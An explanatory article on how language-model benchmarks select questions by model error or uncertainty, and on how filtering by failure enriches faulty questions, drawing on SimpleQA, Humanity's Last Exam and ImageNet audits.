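# Selecting benchmark questions by model uncertainty or by model error

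## What makes a benchmark question good

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare language models, the text-producing programs behind services such as ChatGPT. Each question has an answer key, which is the answer counted as correct. A grader, such as a short piece of code or another language model, checks each response against the key, and the model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly by that check. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (key: Michio Sugeno). GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, answered 38.2% of them correctly.

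Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually release a test on which models score below 50%, then move on to a harder one once scores level off at around 90–95%. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the best score rose from 6.2% at release to above 90% by early 2025. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks it examined no longer separated the top five models well.

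A benchmark builder who wants a harder test can commission harder questions, but experts' time is expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost about 2 million dollars. It is cheaper to gather a large pool of candidate questions and keep only some of them. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000, so the survival share, or fraction of candidates kept, was 23%. The quality of the test then depends on which questions are kept, and a candidate can be good or bad in several largely unrelated ways.

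### Well-posed, shortcut-free and hard

A question is well-posed if it has exactly one defensible answer and the key states that answer correctly. Otherwise it is faulty, because it is ambiguous, has several right answers, or has a wrong key. To prevent such faults, SimpleQA instructed its question writers to ask, for example, in "which city" Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "where" would admit both Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin. Wei and colleagues still found faulty questions in the benchmark. Some asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether to measure it by road or by air. Another asked for the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, on which history.com and Wikipedia disagree. A third asked what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, but it was shown in both 2014 and 2015, and the key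 allows only one answer.

Better wording would fix the distance question and the Lennon question, but not the Nixon question, where someone has to find out which source is right.

A shortcut is a cue in the question or its options that gives away the answer to someone who lacks the knowledge being tested. *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o-mini to write multiple-choice questions and gives it an example of what to avoid. The example asks where the Sydney O-Class Tram mainly operated, with the options Oslo, Sydney, Stockholm and Melbourne. The tram's name gives away the answer, even though the question is well-posed, with one right answer that the key correctly identifies.

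Research on university exams makes the same distinction between the two defects. Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, studied a year of exams at a veterinary college. They list flaws that make a question easier than its writer intended, such as repeating a key word from the question in the right option, and flaws that make it harder, such as vague words like "often". They treated questions with more than one right option, or none, as a separate matter and removed 25 of them before the analysis. Grammatical clues, a category that includes the repeated word, appeared in 15.4% of the multiple-choice questions. Such clues seem to raise scores. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, students averaged 71% on questions with a clue to the right answer and 63% on questions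 without one, but these were different questions, so the clues may not account for the whole gap.

Hardness depends on which models take the test, whereas a faulty question, such as the Lennon question, stays faulty until someone rewrites it. A question is hard for a group of models if most of them cannot recall or work out a correct answer, so one that is hard now may be easy for next year's models.

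A question can have one of these properties without the others. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned SingleOp, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, the 150 remaining questions were well-posed but so easy that 19 of the 24 models they tested made no mistakes. FrontierMath is much harder, and a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, Epoch AI still had to address errors in 42% of them in June 2026. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrections and five removals in the three lower tiers.

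A shortcut doesn't always make a question easy, either. In the exam study with the 71% and 63% averages, some questions had implausible wrong options, which left students fewer answers to guess among. Students still averaged only 51% on these, against 47% on questions without that flaw. A faulty question can also be trivial. One problem in SVAMP, an arithmetic benchmark, describes someone with 14 bags of cookies, 28 cookies in all and 86 candies, and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The problem states the correct answer, 14, but the key is 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

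### What a wrong answer shows

A model that answers 14 to the cookie problem gets no credit. Models that read the problem better are more likely to give that answer, so the problem seems extremely hard to anyone who looks only at the scores. A mark of "wrong" shows only that the grader judged the response to disagree with the key. The cause may be the model, the question and its key, or the grader.

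Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) used these three categories in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, where physicists re-examined failed answers. One grader error they found was on a question about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6·P/18, but the grading program awarded zero. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a grader that rejected "5 dollars" because the key used a dollar sign.

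SimpleQA reports a check that separates the causes of disagreement with an answer key. Another human annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as disagreeing with the key. The grader was wrong in 15 of these cases. In 13, the annotator had answered incompletely or contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 revealed real defects in the questions, from which Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3% of the questions were faulty. Half of the disagreements therefore pointed to a bad question, even though about 97% of the questions were sound. The true share of faulty questions may be a little higher, because this check misses any question on which everyone involved made the same mistake.

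The share of model errors caused by faulty questions or answer keys varies widely between benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues traced 77% of model errors to such faults on SVAMP, 48% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and only 5% on a set of high-school mathematics questions. In three physics benchmarks built from public sources, Ansari and colleagues attributed only 4 of 152 failures to the model. Their reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong model, had failed on every attempt, so that figure does not describe the benchmarks as a whole.

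Removing faults from a test makes it easier, because the faults lower models' scores. Haas and colleagues measured this effect on SimpleQA with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a score that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions the model attempted. The score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when they discarded or corrected questions with conflicting sources, and to 58.4 when they accepted a range of values for numerical answers. Some of the apparent difficulty had come from bad questions and overly strict grading. They then dropped some questions that all the leading models got right, to make the test harder again.

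Faulty questions can have little effect on how models rank. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used a language model to audit the answer keys. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised each of twelve models' scores by two to three points and hardly changed their order. A few faulty questions therefore affect rankings less than they affect estimates of how much models still get wrong.

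A response that matches the answer key is also ambiguous. It may come from knowledge, a shortcut, or a guess, which matches the key one time in four when there are four options.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a builder kept only well-posed, shortcut-free, hard questions and ended up with twenty. The test would still be poor, because the luck of which twenty survived would weigh too much in the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger set of questions that the builder might have used. The quantity of interest is the model's accuracy over that larger set, and the standard error (SE) measures how far the observed score typically falls from it. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

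$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where *a* is the observed accuracy and *n* the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

A model that scores 50% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), about 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of 46.9% to 53.1%. On 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 points, and the interval is 40.2% to 59.8%. Two models of equal ability could easily score eight points apart on the shorter test. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which removes some of the noise because models tend to get the same questions wrong. With this method, if two models score near 50% and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between them must exceed about 3 points on 1,000 questions, or about 10 points on 100, to be statistically significant.

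The formula slightly understates the uncertainty for small tests. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of 100-question tests, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. SimpleQA has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and these carry less information than 119 unrelated questions would.

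When a benchmark builder selects questions from a pool, keeping a share *s* of the candidates multiplies the standard error of a model's score by 1/√*s* at a given accuracy, so keeping 25% doubles it. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions separate the top models better, but some of that link is automatic because their measure of separation includes a standard error of this kind.

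Making a test ten times longer cuts the noise to about a third, but it doesn't reduce the share of faulty questions. If 3% of the pool is faulty and the builder draws from it at random, about 3% of the test will be faulty at any length. Non-random selection can raise or lower that percentage, as well as the share of questions with shortcuts. SimpleQA accepted a question only if at least one of four model responses was wrong. Zong and colleagues argue that wrong answers alone are a poor guide to quality, and propose combining them with a measure of model uncertainty.

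Does selecting questions by model uncertainty, alone or combined with wrong answers, find well-posed and shortcut-free questions better than selecting by wrong answers alone, while leaving enough questions to measure with? And does the resulting test's difficulty come from its questions, or mostly from which models were used to select them?

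## Keeping the questions that models get wrong

Adversarial selection means keeping questions because one or more chosen models, called filter models, answer them wrongly. The builder collects candidate questions, has the filter models answer each one, and compares their answers with the answer key. A question stays if enough of the answers are wrong. Several well-known benchmarks use this procedure to make a test harder. AFLite, an influential early method, was instead meant to remove questions with shortcuts.

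### AFLite and predictable questions

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) devised AFLite while building *WinoGrande*, a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which is a set of 273 puzzles about pronouns. In one puzzle, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the test-taker must say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer. People find such puzzles trivial. By 2019 language models were also getting around 90% of a variant of the set right, but Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on accidental patterns in the wording.

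One of the new crowdsourced puzzles contains such a pattern. In it, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. "Exciting" is a positive word and the monkey likes the balls, so a program can pick "balls" just by matching positive with positive. One puzzle like this does little harm, but people who write many puzzles tend to reuse the same constructions, and a model that trains on thousands of them can learn the pattern.

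AFLite looks for these patterns without anyone having to name them first. Sakaguchi and colleagues started with about 53,000 puzzles that other crowd workers had checked, and went through these steps:

1. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 6,000 of the puzzles and then discarded those 6,000. They used the trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
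2. They picked 10,000 puzzles at random, trained a simple classifier on their embeddings and had it predict the answers to all the others. They did this 64 times, with a new random split each time.
3. They gave each puzzle a score, counting only the rounds in which the classifier had not trained on it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{\text{number of predictions}}$$

4. They removed the 500 puzzles with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75, and went back to step 2 with the rest. They stopped once fewer than 500 puzzles qualified for removal.

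This left 12,282 puzzles, about a quarter of those that entered the filter. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. It is too simple to work through the situation in a puzzle, so if it repeatedly predicts the right answer to a puzzle it was not trained on, it is probably using a pattern that the puzzle shares with others in the dataset.

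Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested whether AFLite removes shortcuts by applying it to SNLI, a dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the full dataset to 62.6% on the filtered one, but this could just mean that the remaining questions were harder. Better evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts comes from a version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence, which isn't enough to do the task properly. Its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still above the one in three expected from guessing.

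Training on filtered data also made RoBERTa rely less on surface cues. On one part of HANS, a test for this reliance, the model's accuracy was 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 46.3% after training on the third of the dataset that AFLite kept.

People's accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that AFLite may remove some questions that are simply easy, along with those that have shortcuts.

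Later benchmark builders also dropped questions that a model gets right, but they used very different models. AFLite's classifiers learn the task only from other questions in the same dataset, so a correct answer suggests a shortcut. GPT-4 trained on a large part of the web, so when it answers a factual question correctly, it has probably learned the fact. Dropping that question makes the test harder, but gives no reason to expect fewer shortcuts.

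### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

AFLite filters a finished dataset. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a second common approach, in which people see a model's answers while they write the questions. OpenAI built SimpleQA this way.

According to Wei and colleagues, a human annotator, whom OpenAI calls an AI trainer, wrote each question and its answer and linked to a web page that supported the answer. The answer had to be one that would never change, so a question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, for example, had to specify the season. The trainer then read four responses from OpenAI models and marked each as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If at least one was incorrect, the trainer could continue with the question. Otherwise, they had to write a new one.

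For most of the work, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4 with different release dates. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5, so that some questions would be easy enough to tell small models apart. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives a slightly different rule, under which most questions had to get a false answer from either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

This filter is lenient. If each of the four responses independently has an 80% chance of being correct, there is a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one is wrong and the question can stay. The result also depends on how often the models guess. A refusal did not count as an incorrect response, so a trainer who saw four refusals had to start again, even though no model had answered correctly.

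OpenAI separately used ChatGPT to check the questions for faults such as missing units or several possible answers, and the trainers revised whatever it flagged. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the answer key and judged whether it had a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. OpenAI dropped a question if the two trainers' answers differed or the second trainer objected to it.

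The two trainers' sources also had to come from at least two different website domains. Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so the trainers often needed one other site that agreed with it, which is weak confirmation if that site copied its facts from Wikipedia.

OpenAI estimates that around 3% of the questions are faulty, based on the 28 defects that a third trainer's answers revealed in a sample of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 3.8%. The estimate assumes that the automatic grader never accepted a wrong answer from the third trainer.

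OpenAI needed these checks because a wrong answer from GPT-4 did not show whether a question was well-posed. Most of the checks relied on paid people. Zong and colleagues instead propose using model uncertainty to help select high-quality questions automatically.

### The rules of other benchmarks

MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions on which the best models had levelled off at 86–87% by early 2024. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*. They gave the MMLU questions to eight small models (6 to 13 billion parameters) and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. Lucky guesses alone are unlikely to get a question removed, because if all eight models guessed independently among four options, more than four would be right only about 3% of the time.

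Besides filtering the questions, Wang and colleagues added more from other sources and used GPT-4-Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. Experts then reviewed the result, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag options marked wrong that might be correct. Among the questions from MMLU, they found 350 wrong answer keys and 385 questions that were unsuitable for other reasons, such as needing a missing image. They also found 1,953 options marked wrong that were correct. The expansion to ten options, which was meant to make guessing harder, had introduced most of these mislabeled options.

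*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) used a much stricter rule. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for a prize pool of $500,000. Each question first went to four to six of the leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and o1. If the question required an exact answer, every model had to fail. The paper gives two versions of the rule for multiple-choice questions. One requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing, and the other allows at most one of them to be right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

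Reviewers with graduate degrees then examined those questions, and the public version of the exam has 2,500 questions. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. They later estimated, after audits and corrections, that experts disagreed about 15.4% of the public questions.

Even this strict filter let through some questions that its own models could answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. The exception for multiple-choice questions may explain some of these correct answers, but Phan and colleagues mainly attribute them to randomness, since a model can fail a question once and get it right the next time. They chose to keep such questions, and they warn that small differences between scores close to zero mean little.

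Benchmark builders still use rules of this kind. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, accepts a question only if at most three of five models answer it correctly. Its guidelines also exclude questions that models fail for a trivial reason, such as mistaking a variable called π for the number π. Contributors therefore have to check why the models failed as well as count the wrong answers.

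| Benchmark | Filter models | A question stays if | Main check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Four responses, mostly from versions of GPT-4 | At least one response is incorrect | A second trainer answers independently; sources from two domains |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from MMLU) | Eight small models | At most four are right | Experts review keys and options |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Four to six leading models of 2024 | None is right (at most one for multiple choice) | Two rounds of review by people with graduate degrees |
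| *Benchmarks in Leipzig* | Five models | At most three are right | Guidelines on answers and on acceptable kinds of failure |

The difficulty of the finished test depends heavily on which models filtered its questions. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, which used small models to filter questions, and 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, for which GPT-4o was itself a filter model. The tests also differ in subject and format, so the filters do not explain the whole gap. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company tests models, now lists both tests as legacy evaluations.

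### Cleaning SimpleQA and filtering it again

Haas and colleagues at Google turned SimpleQA into SimpleQA Verified in 2025. They recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each step, which shows how cleaning and adversarial selection each change a score. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts about 99% of the questions, so its F1 is almost the same as its accuracy over all questions.

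| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' limits on the use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources (answers other than numbers) | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources (numbers) | 1,073 | 56.5 |
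| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that all the filter models get right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Half of the 3,326 questions that Haas and colleagues removed were too similar to others or relied on the same source page. Besides the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, SimpleQA had eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India and seven about which *South Park* episode contains a particular event. Haas and colleagues suspect that many of these groups each came from a single trainer, and they blame poor incentives. The selection rule may have contributed, because a trainer who had found one obscure date that GPT-4 got wrong could expect it to get similar questions wrong too.

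They also used adversarial selection to decide which of several similar questions to keep. If several questions shared a source page, they picked one at random from those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, or from the whole group if there were none. They applied the same preference for hard questions when removing near-duplicates and balancing topics. Through all these steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 stayed between 54.0 and 55.1.

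Haas and colleagues then used the original sources and several models with web search to look for questions on which sources disagreed. They corrected some and removed 145 of the 1,218, or 12%, which is about four times OpenAI's estimate of the share of faulty questions in the whole benchmark. The figure is probably higher partly because they searched harder for conflicts than a single human annotator would. Repeatedly selecting hard questions may also have raised the share of faulty ones, an effect known as error enrichment.

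Multiplying each score by the number of questions gives a rough count of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers. It had about 658 before the removal of the 101 non-numerical questions with conflicting sources, and about 627 afterwards. So it had matched the key on roughly 31 of the 101 (31%), or slightly more if corrected keys had turned some of its other answers from wrong to right. Its score on all 1,218 questions was 54%. Because the model did worse on the 101 questions, a filter that favours wrong answers would tend to keep them. But checking only its wrong answers would have missed almost a third of these bad questions.

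Accepting ranges for numbers added about 20 right answers without removing a question. For example, the answer key for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. An answer of 8,333 was wrong under the old grading, but any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 is now accepted. Of the roughly 200 questions with numerical answers, 96 received a range like this, of about 1% or 5% either way. Most of the others have small counts or other exact values as answers and still need an exact match.

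To make the cleaned test harder again, Haas and colleagues discarded 73 questions that all the filter models had answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell from 58.4 to 55.6. By the same arithmetic, Gemini had answered about 71 of those 73 correctly, and it missed about 446 questions before this step and 444 after it. Its score fell because almost the same set of missed questions made up a larger share of a shorter test.

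A model's score can therefore rise because the test has fewer faults and fall because it has fewer easy questions, even though the model hasn't changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 on the original benchmark and 55.6 on the final one, and the average over all 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested also hardly changed. More of the failures on the original came from conflicting sources and overly strict grading, even though the two tests look equally difficult.

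Haas and colleagues found some of the grading problems by measuring how unsure the grader was. They collected responses from several models, had the automatic grader mark each one ten times at a setting that makes its output highly random, and read the responses on which the marks disagreed most. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and a model answered that she classified three per minute, or 180 per hour. Other responses with inconsistent marks gave the right answer along with extra information, or hedged without quite refusing. The team then rewrote the grader's instructions to cover such cases. This already uses model uncertainty to improve a benchmark, although the uncertainty is about the mark rather than the answer to the question.

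### Scores on SimpleQA Verified

In Haas and colleagues' 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1, 55.6, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3 and o3 with 51.9. GPT-4o scored 34.9. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how much the best current models can still improve on the benchmark.

Models get almost everything right with web search, so Haas and colleagues recommend the test only for measuring what a model can recall unaided. These near-perfect scores also suggest that few wrong reference answers remain. However, models with web search had helped decide which questions to remove or correct, and that process produced some of the agreement between the models' answers and the reference answers.

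Scores from before and after the summer of 2026 are also hard to compare. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, and it retired all the scores measured without that instruction. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions that a model declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1%.

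In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% of all the questions correctly, against 50.9% for GPT-5. But it attempted only about a third of them and got 54.1% of those right, while GPT-5 got 53.8% of its attempts right. A low score can therefore reflect caution as well as ignorance, although these results don't show that Claude Opus 4 knew as much as GPT-5, because it may have attempted the questions it found easiest. When used as a filter under SimpleQA's original rule, a cautious model would have let fewer questions through than a model that guessed, even if the two knew exactly the same facts.

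## Why selection by failure collects faulty questions

Filter models usually fail a question with a wrong answer key, however well they know the subject, because they get credit only if they give the same wrong answer as the key. They fail a sound question mostly when they cannot answer it. Adversarial selection therefore tends to remove sound questions faster than faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions among those that remain, an effect called error enrichment.

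### How the faulty share grows

Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate questions, of which 30 are faulty. The filter models fail 24 of the 30 faulty questions and 97 of the 970 sound ones. The builder keeps these 121 questions, so about 20% of the selected questions are faulty, compared with 3% of the original pool.

The same calculation works for any pool. Let *N* be the number of candidates, π the share of them that are faulty, *c* the fraction of the faulty questions that survive, and *f* the survival share. The pool contains π*N* faulty questions, so π*cN* faulty questions survive, out of *fN* survivors in total. Dividing one by the other gives θ, the faulty share after selection:

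$$\theta = \frac{\pi c N}{f N} = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

In the example, θ = (0.03 × 0.8)/0.121, or about 0.198. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses this relation to study image benchmarks.

Selection raises the faulty share whenever *c* is greater than *f*, that is, whenever faulty questions survive more often than the average question. Since *c* cannot exceed 1, the faulty share after selection cannot exceed π/*f*. A filter that keeps half of the pool can at most double the faulty share. A filter that keeps 5% could raise it from 3% to 60%.

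Better filter models can make the problem worse. Suppose stronger models replace the ones in the example and fail only 19 of the 970 sound questions, but still fail 24 of the faulty ones. The test would then have 43 questions, 56% of them faulty. If the models made no mistakes, they would fail only questions that were faulty or whose answers the grader misjudged.

How often a faulty question survives the filter depends on what is wrong with it. If the answer key is wrong, a model is marked correct only if it makes the same error, so adversarial selection collects these questions. If the question is ambiguous, a model may happen to choose the reading that the writer intended, and the filter then removes the question. Adversarial selection also tends to remove questions with shortcuts that the filter models can use to answer correctly.

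### Guo's measurements on ImageNet

Measuring error enrichment requires checking the answers to all the candidates, including those that the filter discards. Few text benchmarks offer such checks, but ImageNet does. Its validation set consists of 50,000 photographs, each with a label that serves as the answer key and assigns the photograph to one of 1,000 classes, such as a breed of dog.

People have relabelled the whole set twice. For ReImageNet, annotators started from scratch and drew a box around each noticeable object. For ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that a group of models had proposed. Guo, a researcher at Meta, counts a label as wrong if its class is not among those the annotators found in the photograph. By this definition, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong based on the ReImageNet annotations and 15.7% based on ReaL. For 86% of the images, the two agree on whether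 the original label is right, so it is somewhat uncertain which labels are wrong.

Guo used 103 image classifiers as filter models, applied hundreds of different filters to the photographs, and counted the wrong labels among the survivors. These are some of the results, judged by ReImageNet:

| An image stays if | Survival share | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 11.1% |
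| One classifier (ResNet-50) gets it wrong | 23.5% | 28% |
| Four classifiers all get it wrong | 10.8% | 41% |
| 66 classifiers all get it wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

The strictest filter in the table kept 1,892 images. By the formula, it kept about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones, so a wrongly labelled image was about 13 times as likely to be kept.

The correctly labelled survivors were often not hard in the way a benchmark builder wants. A further 26% of the survivors had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could fail by naming a different object in the picture. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the 66 classifiers could name.

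Each time the filter discards half of the remaining images, the share of wrong labels among the survivors rises by a factor of about 1.4. The factor is 1.34 if the builder adds more classifiers and 1.49 if the builder requires one classifier to fail on more crops of the same photograph. The factor would be 2 if every wrongly labelled image survived, so a factor of 1.4 means that each halving also removes about 30% of the remaining wrong labels.

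Guo fitted this curve using the 66 classifiers, which had all learned from ImageNet's labels, and then tested it on two groups of classifiers with different training. The curve's predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points in both groups, so the pattern does not depend on one kind of model. The curve was less accurate on other images. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 photographs, it predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong would have wrong labels, but 67% did.

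Selecting by failure can produce a test with many wrong labels even from a very clean pool, if models have nearly mastered the task. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong. But the best classifiers hardly ever miss a correctly labelled image, and the strictest filters built from a group of strong classifiers kept only 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled.

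Guo also tested VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, which is closer to a text benchmark. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo calls that answer disputed if fewer than five people gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of the questions in the whole sample and 66% of the questions that six models all failed. For one of these questions, about what a man is doing, the official answer is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people gave. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, but a question like this doesn't have exactly one defensible answer.

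### Selecting by low confidence in the label

Guo compared selecting images by failure with selecting them by the classifiers' probabilities. For each image, he averaged the probability that the 66 classifiers gave to its label. He then kept the images with the lowest averages, as many as the strictest filter had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. The two selections shared 77% of their images.

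Selecting questions by low confidence instead of failure would therefore have made little difference on ImageNet, so a finer measure than right or wrong may not avoid faulty questions. But Guo measured confidence in the label, which is not the same as how unsure a classifier is. If a classifier is 99% sure that a photograph labelled "wolf" shows a husky, it gives "wolf" a very low probability without being unsure. Guo's ranking mixes such confident errors with cases where the classifier was unsure, so it does not test a measure of uncertainty that ignores the answer key.

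Some tools for finding label errors work almost the same way as these filters. They flag items where a model's prediction differs from the label so that people can check them, while a builder who selects by failure keeps those items as test questions.

### Benchmarks that people checked afterwards

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs from the web that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. People then picked out the clear images of single objects. For Guo's study, one annotator judged 200 of the photographs without seeing any model's output, and could decide on 140 of them. Of those 140, 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). This is about the same as the 11.1% in ImageNet as a whole, so the released benchmark has no measurable excess of wrong labels.

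The filter itself still seems to select for wrong labels. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, without the human selection, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24%. The most likely explanation for the lower figure in ImageNet-A is that people removed most of the bad images. The comparison is indirect, because the photographs come from different sources and the original filter used a second classifier that Guo did not reproduce. The annotator also found 60 of the 200 images unclear. The share of wrong labels would be 7% if all of those were counted as correct and 37% if all were counted as wrong.

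AdVQA provides similar evidence. It collected picture questions that had fooled a model and kept each one only if at least two other people agreed it was valid. Guo expected more disputed answers than in VQA v2 but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%. He thinks the validity check explains this, although he proposed that explanation after seeing the numbers.

Some human checking can still leave many faulty questions in a benchmark. ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark of images that a classifier got wrong, was released after 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed. Guo matched 5,464 of the remaining images to photographs with a clear ReImageNet annotation, and for 32% of them, none of the labels that ImageNet-Hard accepts was correct.

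AI reviewers were an unreliable substitute for people. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check the labels, and counted an error only when both reported one. They caught one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found in the ImageNet-A sample, but 65% in the parts of ImageNet-Hard that come from sources other than ImageNet.

Checking the labels can leave a test that is clean and hard, but much shorter. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. Another 36 classifiers that were not used in the selection averaged 22% accuracy on the larger set and 44% on the verified one. Roughly half of the larger set's apparent difficulty came from wrong labels, since 48% of these classifiers' errors were on mislabelled photographs.

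### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

All of Guo's results involve images. He says a companion manuscript on the answer keys of text benchmarks is in preparation. For text, the most closely examined example is Humanity's Last Exam, whose filter kept only questions that several leading models of 2024 had failed.

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

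Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, responded with their own review. They estimated that experts disagreed on 18% of the questions in biology, chemistry and health, compared with 15.4% across the whole public exam. If one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, their estimate rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how many experts have to object. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they intend to keep revising.

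Physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions its reviewers examined closely had incorrect or physically impossible answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of stress cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

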